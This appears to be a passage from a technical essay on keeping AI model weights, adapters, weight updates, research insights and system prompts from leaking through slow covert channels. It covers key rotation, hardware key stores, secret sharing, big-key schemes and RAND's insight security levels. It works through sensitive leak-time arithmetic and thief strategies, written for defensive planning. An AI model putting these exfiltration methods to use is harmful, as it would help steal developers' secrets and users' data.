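Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The system's owner states how many bits may leak, within what time and with what accuracy. For the example host, a rule might forbid any channel from carrying 128 bits of the key within the key's lifetime.

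A thief who receives a key with a few wrong bits can correct them by guessing. If each of the 256 bits has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the received key has about a 95 per cent chance of containing no more than five errors. There are about nine billion ways to change up to five bits, and a computer can try them all in minutes if the thief has the encrypted file to test them on. A rule that counted only perfect copies would therefore be too weak.

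The 1994 paper does not say how to choose the three numbers and describes them as only part of the intended criterion. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* makes a related distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise and systems that fail only if information leaks fast enough. The key partition belongs to the first group. An evaluator should therefore ask how much a channel can carry before the key expires, including any bursts, as well as its average rate.

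### Changing the key

An owner who can't close a slow channel can replace the key before too much of it has leaked. If the channel carries r bits per second and the key exists for L seconds, the key stays safe as long as

r × L ≤ B,

where B is the number of bits the owner can afford to lose. Losing 128 bits of a 256-bit key leaves 128 unknown bits, which is still beyond any practical search. The key's longest safe lifetime is then as follows:

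| Maximum rate of the channel | Longest safe lifetime |
|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | About 2 minutes |
| 0.1 bits per second | About 21 minutes |
| 0.01 bits per second | About 3.6 hours |
| 0.001 bits per second | About 36 hours |
| 0.000004 bits per second | About 1 year |

The rate has to include every channel an attacker can use at the same time. For a channel that works in bursts, the owner should replace r × L with the most data the channel could carry during the lifetime.

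This is stricter than the calculation in the National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide, which proposed a limit of 0.002 bits per second for 64-bit keys that last eight hours. At that rate, the thief would have about 29 bits after four hours, leaving about 35 to guess. A modern computer could try every combination of those remaining bits in minutes, so the thief could read the data for nearly half the key's lifetime. The guide's method needs a margin for guessing, and 64-bit keys are too short to provide one.

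Changing the storage key every 21 minutes means decrypting and re-encrypting 500 gigabytes each time, at about 390 megabytes a second. Fast disks can do this, but the work would never stop. Many storage systems avoid it by encrypting the file with a data key and encrypting the data key with a master key. The owner can replace the master key quickly because only the small data key needs re-encrypting. If the data key leaks, however, replacing the master key does not protect the file.

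Changing the key does not protect an encrypted copy that the thief has already made, because the old key still opens it. The old key's lifetime L ends only when the owner has destroyed every copy of that key. An owner who keeps old keys to read old backups has barely shortened their lifetime, and must also re-encrypt or destroy those backups to benefit from the change. The stolen copy stays locked only if the owner destroys the old key before the thief has enough of it to recover the rest.

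### Hardware that keeps the key inside

A better defence is to keep the key in a hardware key store, where no program can read it. Software sends requests to a chip, which uses the key and returns only the result. A malicious program might still be able to use the chip to decrypt the weights, but the thief would then have to move 500 gigabytes of decrypted data past the cap instead of a small key.

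Control SC-28(3) of the SL5 standard requires each AI chip in a weight enclave to have a separate secure element for the keys that protect its data and the keys that prove its identity. The host computer must have no access to this element. The identity key can be a set of tiny fuses set during manufacture. Data arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only after it has blocked the host from its memory. The SL5 Task Force also requires protection against physical tampering wherever the chip holds unencrypted data, and suggests that a chip could erase its secrets when it detects an attack.

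The guidance on SC-28(3) deals with the keys inside these chips. For transfers between enclaves, the standard calls for encrypted media and "appropriate physical safeguards", but that guidance does not specify where the owner should keep the key. The same hardware could protect it, provided the chip that reads the disk also decrypts it. In a system with a master key and a data key, a key store that holds only the master key may pass the data key to ordinary software. That software then has a 256-bit secret in memory, which the thief can leak as easily as before.

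Current hardware does not fully meet the standard. According to the task force, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on protected parts of the main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. The task force also says that commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. It lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

A key store that several partitions share can also create new covert channels. In *Virtualization of a Processor-based Crypto-Protection Mechanism and Integration within a Separation Kernel*, Bhaskara, Levin and colleagues designed a system that combines a separation kernel with key-protecting hardware. The hardware had to save and restore its state whenever the kernel switched virtual machines, and the kernel needed changes to minimise the covert channels that the combination created. The owner of the example host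 could avoid most of these problems by giving only the key partition access to the key store, but the weights partition would then need another way to get its data decrypted.

Hardware storage gives signing keys less protection. A malicious program can have the chip sign one piece of hostile software and then leak the signature, which may be only 512 bits long. The key stays in the chip, but the thief can now pass the software off as genuine. The owner therefore also has to control what the chip signs, for example by requiring two people to approve each request on separate equipment.

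### Dividing the key

An owner can also split the key K into two shares. One share, A, is a random string of 256 bits. The other is

B = K ⊕ A,

where ⊕ compares the strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining A and B in the same way recovers K, while either share alone reveals nothing about it. Adi Shamir published a more flexible method in 1979. For a key that any three of five people can recover, the owner chooses random numbers a and b and computes

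f(x) = K + ax + bx²

for x = 1 to 5, using arithmetic modulo a large prime number. Each person receives one value. Three values determine the curve and therefore K, but two leave every possible key equally likely.

Splitting a key forces the thief to reach more than one place, but it doesn't necessarily slow the theft. If each of two shares has its own channel of 1 bit per second, two senders can leak them at the same time, and the thief still has the key in about four minutes.

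The owner could try to stop this by replacing the shares every minute. A fresh random string R turns A into A ⊕ R and B into B ⊕ R, but K stays the same, so the file does not need re-encrypting. This helps against a thief who can reach only one share at a time, because combining an old A with a new B does not give K. Two coordinated senders can still leak the first 60 bits of both shares in the first minute, which gives the first 60 bits of K. They leak the next 60 bits in the second minute, and by the fifth they have the whole key.

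*Thinking Inside The Box* (2024) cites research from 2019 and 2021 on "leakage-resilient" secret sharing, which aims to keep the secret safe even if some information leaks from every share. Such schemes protect the shares in storage, but most systems reassemble the key before using it, which makes it an ordinary 256-bit secret in one place again.

Encrypting the file twice avoids this if two separate devices each hold only one of the keys and remove one layer of encryption. The SL5 standard uses this arrangement for network links between sites, where traffic must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. The stated purpose is to protect against flaws in one supplier's product, but the arrangement would also force a thief to leak keys from two different devices. The drawback for stored weights is that the owner would have to decrypt 500 gigabytes twice.

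### Keys too large to leak

The remaining approach is to make the key enormous, which gives it the same advantage as the weights. The underlying theory, called the bounded retrieval model, dates to 2006. It assumes that malicious software can read the whole key and compute anything from it, but can send out only a limited amount of data. Bellare and Dai's *Defending Against Key Exfiltration* uses the example of a 100-gigabyte key of which an attacker can leak 10 gigabytes.

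Size alone is not enough. Suppose the system reduces the 100 gigabytes to a 256-bit key with a standard hash function, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short, random-looking string, and encrypts everything with the result. The malicious software can do the same calculation and leak the 256 bits. A big-key scheme therefore uses different parts of the key for each message:

1. The program picks a short random number.
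2. It uses this number to choose a set of random positions in the big key.
3. It reads the data at those positions and hashes them into a short key.
4. It encrypts the message with the short key and stores the random number alongside it.

Anyone with the big key can read the same positions and recover the short key. A thief with a tenth of the big key will almost certainly lack some of the data at those positions.

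Working out how many positions to read is hard because the thief does not have to leak an exact portion of the key. If the program reads single bits, a thief who has copied a tenth of the key knows each bit with 10 per cent probability and otherwise guesses, so each answer is right 55 per cent of the time. A thief who instead leaks a compressed approximation of the whole key, also a tenth of its length, can match about 68 per cent of its bits, according to Shannon's theory. The program has to read more bits to be equally safe against this approach.

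Bellare and Dai proved how many reads are enough, whatever the thief chooses to leak. For the 100-gigabyte key, the program needs 271 reads if it uses one bit from each, but only 43 if it uses a 512-byte block. The thief's chance of predicting all the blocks is then at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. The program would need 39 reads even if the thief could only copy a tenth of the blocks, so with large blocks, protecting against every kind of leak takes few extra reads. If each read takes 10 milliseconds, as on a typical hard disk, using blocks reduces the delay from about 2.7 seconds to 0.4. An earlier scheme that Bellare helped design used single bits.

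On the example host, leaking 10 gigabytes of the key would take about 25 years at 100 bits per second. At the cap of 63,000 bits per second it would take 15 days, far less than the two years for the full weights. A truly random key can't be compressed, so the thief can't get the 13.9-fold reduction that is possible with weights. But the owner must not generate the key from a short starting value, because a thief could leak that value instead.

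The method has a serious weakness when the secret is one large file. In the security model, the thief leaks data from the big key before the program chooses the positions for a message. But the weights have already been encrypted, so malicious software present when the host decrypts them can wait for the short key and leak that. The file has only one short key, so the thief again needs to leak only 256 bits.

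The owner could split the weights into 500,000 pieces of one megabyte, each with its own positions and short key. The thief would then have to leak 128 million bits, which would take about four years at 1 bit per second, 15 days at 100 bits per second and 34 minutes at the cap. Decrypting the whole file would take 21.5 million reads from the big key. This would take less than four minutes on a solid-state drive at 100,000 reads a second, but two and a half days on a hard disk. The proof does not cover a thief who watches the short keys, so this design would need its own analysis.

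Big keys have other drawbacks. The owner has to store, back up and move another 100 gigabytes, and someone who can physically steal the encrypted weights may be able to take the big key too. The method also works only if the encryption program and its source of random numbers are trustworthy. It cannot protect signing keys, because malicious software can produce one signature with the big key and leak the signature.

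Logins are more promising, because the server can issue a new challenge each time. Bellare and Dai describe a user who keeps a 100-gigabyte secret on a USB stick and plugs it into a computer that may be infected, while the server stores only a short public key. Their preliminary version took a few seconds per login. They expected the slowness of USB sticks to limit how much malware could steal, but malware could copy 10 gigabytes in under two minutes from a stick that reads at 100 megabytes a second. The protection would then depend on how much data can leave the computer.

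*IBE with Incompressible Master Secret and Small Identity Secrets* (2022) notes that generating the very large secret key in these schemes is normally slow, although encryption needs only a small public key and decryption reads only small parts of the secret one. *Public-Key Quantum Fire and Key-Fire From Classical Oracles* (2025) explores a more distant possibility, a key held as a quantum state that stays safe however much ordinary data leaks. For the example host, a hardware key store that does its own decrypting is more practical, because it leaves the thief no short key to send.

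## Adapters, weight differences and research secrets

Many of an AI developer's secrets are larger than a 256-bit key but much smaller than a full set of weights. A covert channel that would take centuries to leak a model may leak one of these secrets in days or seconds.

### The size of an adapter

The most common way to build an adapter, the small add-on that tunes a large base model, is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method from 2021. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) can change every entry. LoRA leaves the original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

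W′ = W + AB.

If W has d_in rows and d_out columns, A has d_in rows and r columns, and B has r rows and d_out columns. The number r, called the rank, is usually small. Training adjusts only A and B, so the adapter needs

r(d_in + d_out)

parameters for each matrix it changes. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 adapter for it has only 65,536 parameters, 256 times fewer. For two whole models, with 16 bits per parameter, the sizes and leak times are:

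| | Smaller adapter | Larger adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each matrix | 4,096 by 4,096 | 16,384 by 16,384 |
| Rank | 8 | 16 |
| Matrices adapted | 2 in each of 32 layers | 4 in each of 100 layers |
| Parameters | 4.19 million | 210 million |
| File size | 8.4 megabytes | 419 megabytes |
| Time at 100 bits per second | About 8 days | About 388 days |
| Time at the example host's cap | About 18 minutes | About 15 hours |

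The cap of 63,000 bits per second would delay the theft of the full weights by two years but would hardly delay the theft of either adapter. A slow covert channel could carry the smaller adapter within two weeks.

An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so it is worth stealing only if that model is openly available or the thief has already stolen it. When a company adapts an open model, the adapter may be the only secret weights it has to protect, and the thief can download the base model's several hundred gigabytes.

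### Adapters of a few bytes

Useful adapters can be far smaller than these. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, describe TinyLoRA, which first breaks each matrix W into its strongest directions and keeps these fixed as U, Σ and V. The update is then

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ,

where each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many matrices can share the same numbers, so the whole adapter can shrink to a single parameter.

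The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem and receives a reward if the answer is right. After training on difficult mathematics problems, it had these average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Parameters trained | Size at 16 bits each | Average score | Time to leak at 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.3% | – |
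| 13 | 26 bytes | 50.1% | About 3.5 minutes |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 53.2% | About 52 minutes |
| 100,352 | 201 kilobytes | 54.6% | About 19 days |
| All 7.6 billion | 15.2 gigabytes | 55.2% | About 3,900 years |

The 13-parameter adapter takes up 208 bits, less than the example host's storage key, yet it produced about two-thirds of the improvement that full training did. The thief would also need the random matrices, but a program can regenerate those from a short seed.

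The paper's best-known result is less certain. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters raised the model's score from 76 to 91 per cent. Elsewhere they report 88.2 per cent for the same untrained model, a figure taken from an earlier study, and 91.8 per cent after training 13 parameters. The gain could therefore be 15 points or less than 4, depending on how one tests the untrained model. The first and last rows of the table above also come from that earlier study.

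A 26-byte adapter can't hold much new knowledge, since 26 bytes store only 26 characters of plain text. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already contains the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changes its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions.

Their account of reinforcement learning supports this. If the model makes k attempts at a problem and each is marked right or wrong, the marks carry at most k bits. The GSM8K training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so the marks carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Supervised training, in which the model imitates written answers, has no such marks to separate the useful features of an answer from the incidental ones. It reached only 83 per cent on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120, compared with 95 per cent for reinforcement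 learning.

Supervised training worked best with at least a million parameters. At 16 bits each, a million parameters would take about 44 hours to leak at 100 bits per second. An adapter that teaches a model a company's private facts or writing style is more likely to be this size than a few bytes.

The experiments covered only mathematics. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same result, and Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to approach their best scores. Morris and colleagues infer that models with trillions of parameters might need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks, but this extrapolates far beyond the models they tested.

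### Updating a stolen copy

A thief who already has an older version of a model needs to steal only the changes to its weights. The older version may come from an earlier theft, or the developer may have released it openly and then trained it further in secret. This doesn't work if the developer trains the new model from scratch, because the new weights then have no useful relation to the old ones.

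The malicious sender needs both versions to compute the difference. The owner of the example host can make this harder by deleting old versions from the weights partition. But an egress cap does not stop an attacker from bringing an old version in.

*BitDelta* (2024) compresses the difference between a base model and a fine-tuned one. If Δ is the difference for one matrix, the method replaces it with

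α × sign(Δ).

It therefore uses one bit per weight to record whether the weight went up or down, and moves all of them by the same distance α. A short calibration then adjusts the values of α to bring the rebuilt model's outputs closer to the fine-tuned model's. The rebuilt models kept most of the fine-tuned models' performance. *Seeing Delta Parameters as JPEG Images* (2025) reports a 16-fold saving from this and a similar method for 16-bit models.

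On the example host, a 16-fold reduction would leave about 31 gigabytes, which would take 46 days to send at the cap. The thief in the earlier compression example needed 52 days without an older copy. The difference method therefore saves less than a week, although it may also avoid the retraining that such heavily compressed weights need.

The changes can be much smaller if the two versions are only a few training steps apart. In reinforcement learning, developers often train a model on one group of machines and generate its attempts on another, so they have to keep copying the latest weights across. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 per cent of the 16-bit weights stay exactly the same from one step to the next.

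Rounding explains most of this. The training machines keep a 32-bit copy in which nearly every weight changes at each step. BF16, the 16-bit format used, cannot represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.01 therefore has to move by about 0.00004 before its 16-bit value changes. A typical step moves it by about 0.000003, so this may take 13 steps in the same direction.

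Miahi and Belilovsky reduced each update for a model with 7 billion parameters from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the receiving machines could rebuild the new weights exactly. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured reductions of 60- to 101-fold for models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, also without loss.

A 100-fold reduction would shrink the example host's 500 gigabytes to 5. Sending 5 gigabytes would take about a week at the cap but nearly 13 years at 100 bits per second, so the shortcut weakens the cap much more than it helps a slow covert channel.

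These measurements cover a single step, whereas the training runs in the two studies lasted 400 and 500 steps. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98 per cent of weights were still unchanged after eight steps. They also cite earlier work in which 5 to 30 per cent of weights differed between versions further apart. If a fraction f of the weights has changed, in random positions, the thief needs about

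H(f) + 16f bits per weight.

H is the entropy function used earlier for noisy channels. The first term records which weights changed, and the second gives their new values. For the example host this gives:

| Weights changed | Data to send | Time at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34 gigabytes | About 50 days |
| 30% | 178 gigabytes | About 259 days |

If an approximate copy is good enough, the thief would probably do better with the one-bit method than by compressing the new values further. An old copy is therefore a large advantage only if it is almost up to date. The thief also could not easily follow the training as it happens, because each step would produce about another 5 gigabytes and the cap lets through only 685 megabytes a day.

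Storing weights in fewer bits makes the differences even smaller. Hu and colleagues found that in an 8-bit format, only 0.07 per cent of a 30-billion-parameter model's weights changed per step. If the example host's 500 gigabytes held 8-bit weights that changed at the same rate, one step's changes would take up about 0.8 gigabytes and leak out in little more than a day.

Developers may themselves also send these differences between sites. Miahi and Belilovsky did so over the public internet in a live test. Someone with a recent copy of the weights who could read that traffic could keep the copy current, so the updates need the same encryption as the weights. The owner would also have to set the cap high enough to let the updates through.

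### Ideas that fit into a conversation

The formula for LoRA was a small but valuable secret before it was published, because anyone who learned it could have applied it to any suitable model. RAND's 2024 study of weight security largely left such knowledge aside. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as model designs, training methods, ways of cleaning data and tricks for running models cheaply.

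They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Insights lack what they call a natural "size defense", because some of the most important ones are short enough to pass on in a phone call.

A 500-character code excerpt contains 4,000 bits, so it would leak in 40 seconds at 100 bits per second and in 67 minutes at 1 bit per second. A complete training system with 30,000 lines of code, at 40 characters a line, would take about 27 hours at 100 bits per second and 111 days at 1 bit per second without compression.

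A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs computers, data and engineers to apply a stolen research insight. That insight can then improve every model the thief trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival that stole this method before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have made each of its later models more useful.

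The RAND team listed 44 ways to steal insights, including six that its earlier work on weights did not cover. The six include drawing researchers into apparently innocent conversations, recruiting or questioning former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers who tried to read sensitive information this way succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts. A spy who can use such methods may not need a covert channel.

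The study adds five insight security levels (ISLs) to RAND's five levels for weights:

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of networks and important devices |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; training for staff |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords; monitored transfers between them; no personal devices for research |
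| ISL4 | Leading state hacking groups | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; few or no shared resources; two people needed to open the most sensitive material |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | Isolated buildings; no remote work; staff restricted to one top-level compartment; formally verified kernels such as seL4 |

The central idea is to divide the research into compartments so that no single theft reveals all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different data. Without compartments, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL3, the researcher receives only a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and the summary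 carries a hidden mark that identifies the recipient. At ISL5, the two teams work in separate buildings, and the researcher does not know who is on the other team.

A separation kernel can enforce such divisions on a shared machine, but the seL4 proof does not cover timing channels, and even a slow timing channel could leak a short piece of code. The ISL4 rule against shared databases, file systems and services would remove some possible channels. The compartments would also need covert channel analysis with limits suited to short secrets, like those needed for keys.

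Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their levels on published literature and the judgement of 20 specialists, not on tests of whether the measures work. The specialists largely agreed on compartments, the danger from insiders and the two lowest levels. They disagreed about costly physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding. Most of those with a background in intelligence considered these measures essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Many also disagreed about whether the protection at the higher levels would justify the lost productivity, since researchers would have to give up much of their freedom to talk, travel and work from home.

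The SL5 Task Force also counts AI research and software among the assets that need protection. Many experiments run outside the weight enclaves, where the larger network's isolation protects them but the strict cap on each enclave does not.

### Prompts and user data

A service may also hold a secret system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation. A 2,000-word prompt is about 96,000 bits and would leak in 16 minutes at 100 bits per second.

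User data can take up far more space than the weights, but a thief does not need all of it. At 100 bits per second, a ten-page conversation would take about 40 minutes to send, so a thief could steal about 13,000 of them in a year. A malicious program could search the records inside the host and send only the most damaging ones.

### Whether small secrets expire first

The owner might reply that these leaks matter less than their speed suggests, because many small secrets soon lose their value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues account for this with an insight's "shelf life", which ends when something better replaces the insight or someone else discovers it independently.

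They cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. A secret that halves a developer's computing costs might therefore be worth about eight months of general progress. If a secret loses its value after eight months, or 21 million seconds, the National Computer Security Center's method of dividing size by useful life gives these limits:

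| Secret | Size in bits | Limit in bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 13-parameter adapter | 208 | 0.00001 |
| 500 characters of code | 4,000 | 0.0002 |
| Smaller LoRA adapter | 67 million | 3 |
| Larger LoRA adapter | 3.4 billion | 160 |
| One step's changes to the example host's weights | 40 billion | 1,900 |
| One-bit difference for the example host's weights | 250 billion | 12,000 |

Expiry protects the larger items. A channel of 1 bit per second would need more than two years to leak even the smaller LoRA adapter, which would be out of date by then. Expiry gives almost no protection to a short piece of code unless the owner can limit the channel to about 16 bits a day.

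Some insights also last much longer than eight months. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, dates from 2017, and later improvements have built on it rather than replaced it. Owners also can't revoke a leaked idea the way they can a leaked key.

How easily a thief could reproduce a secret depends on what went into it. The 13-parameter adapter for GSM8K is a poor target, because anyone with the open base model and the public problems can train a similar one. An adapter trained on private medical records or on answers written by hired experts would be much harder to recreate.

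The cost of reproducing a training method is also easy to underestimate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which excludes earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A thief who learns which methods worked can skip many of the failed experiments.
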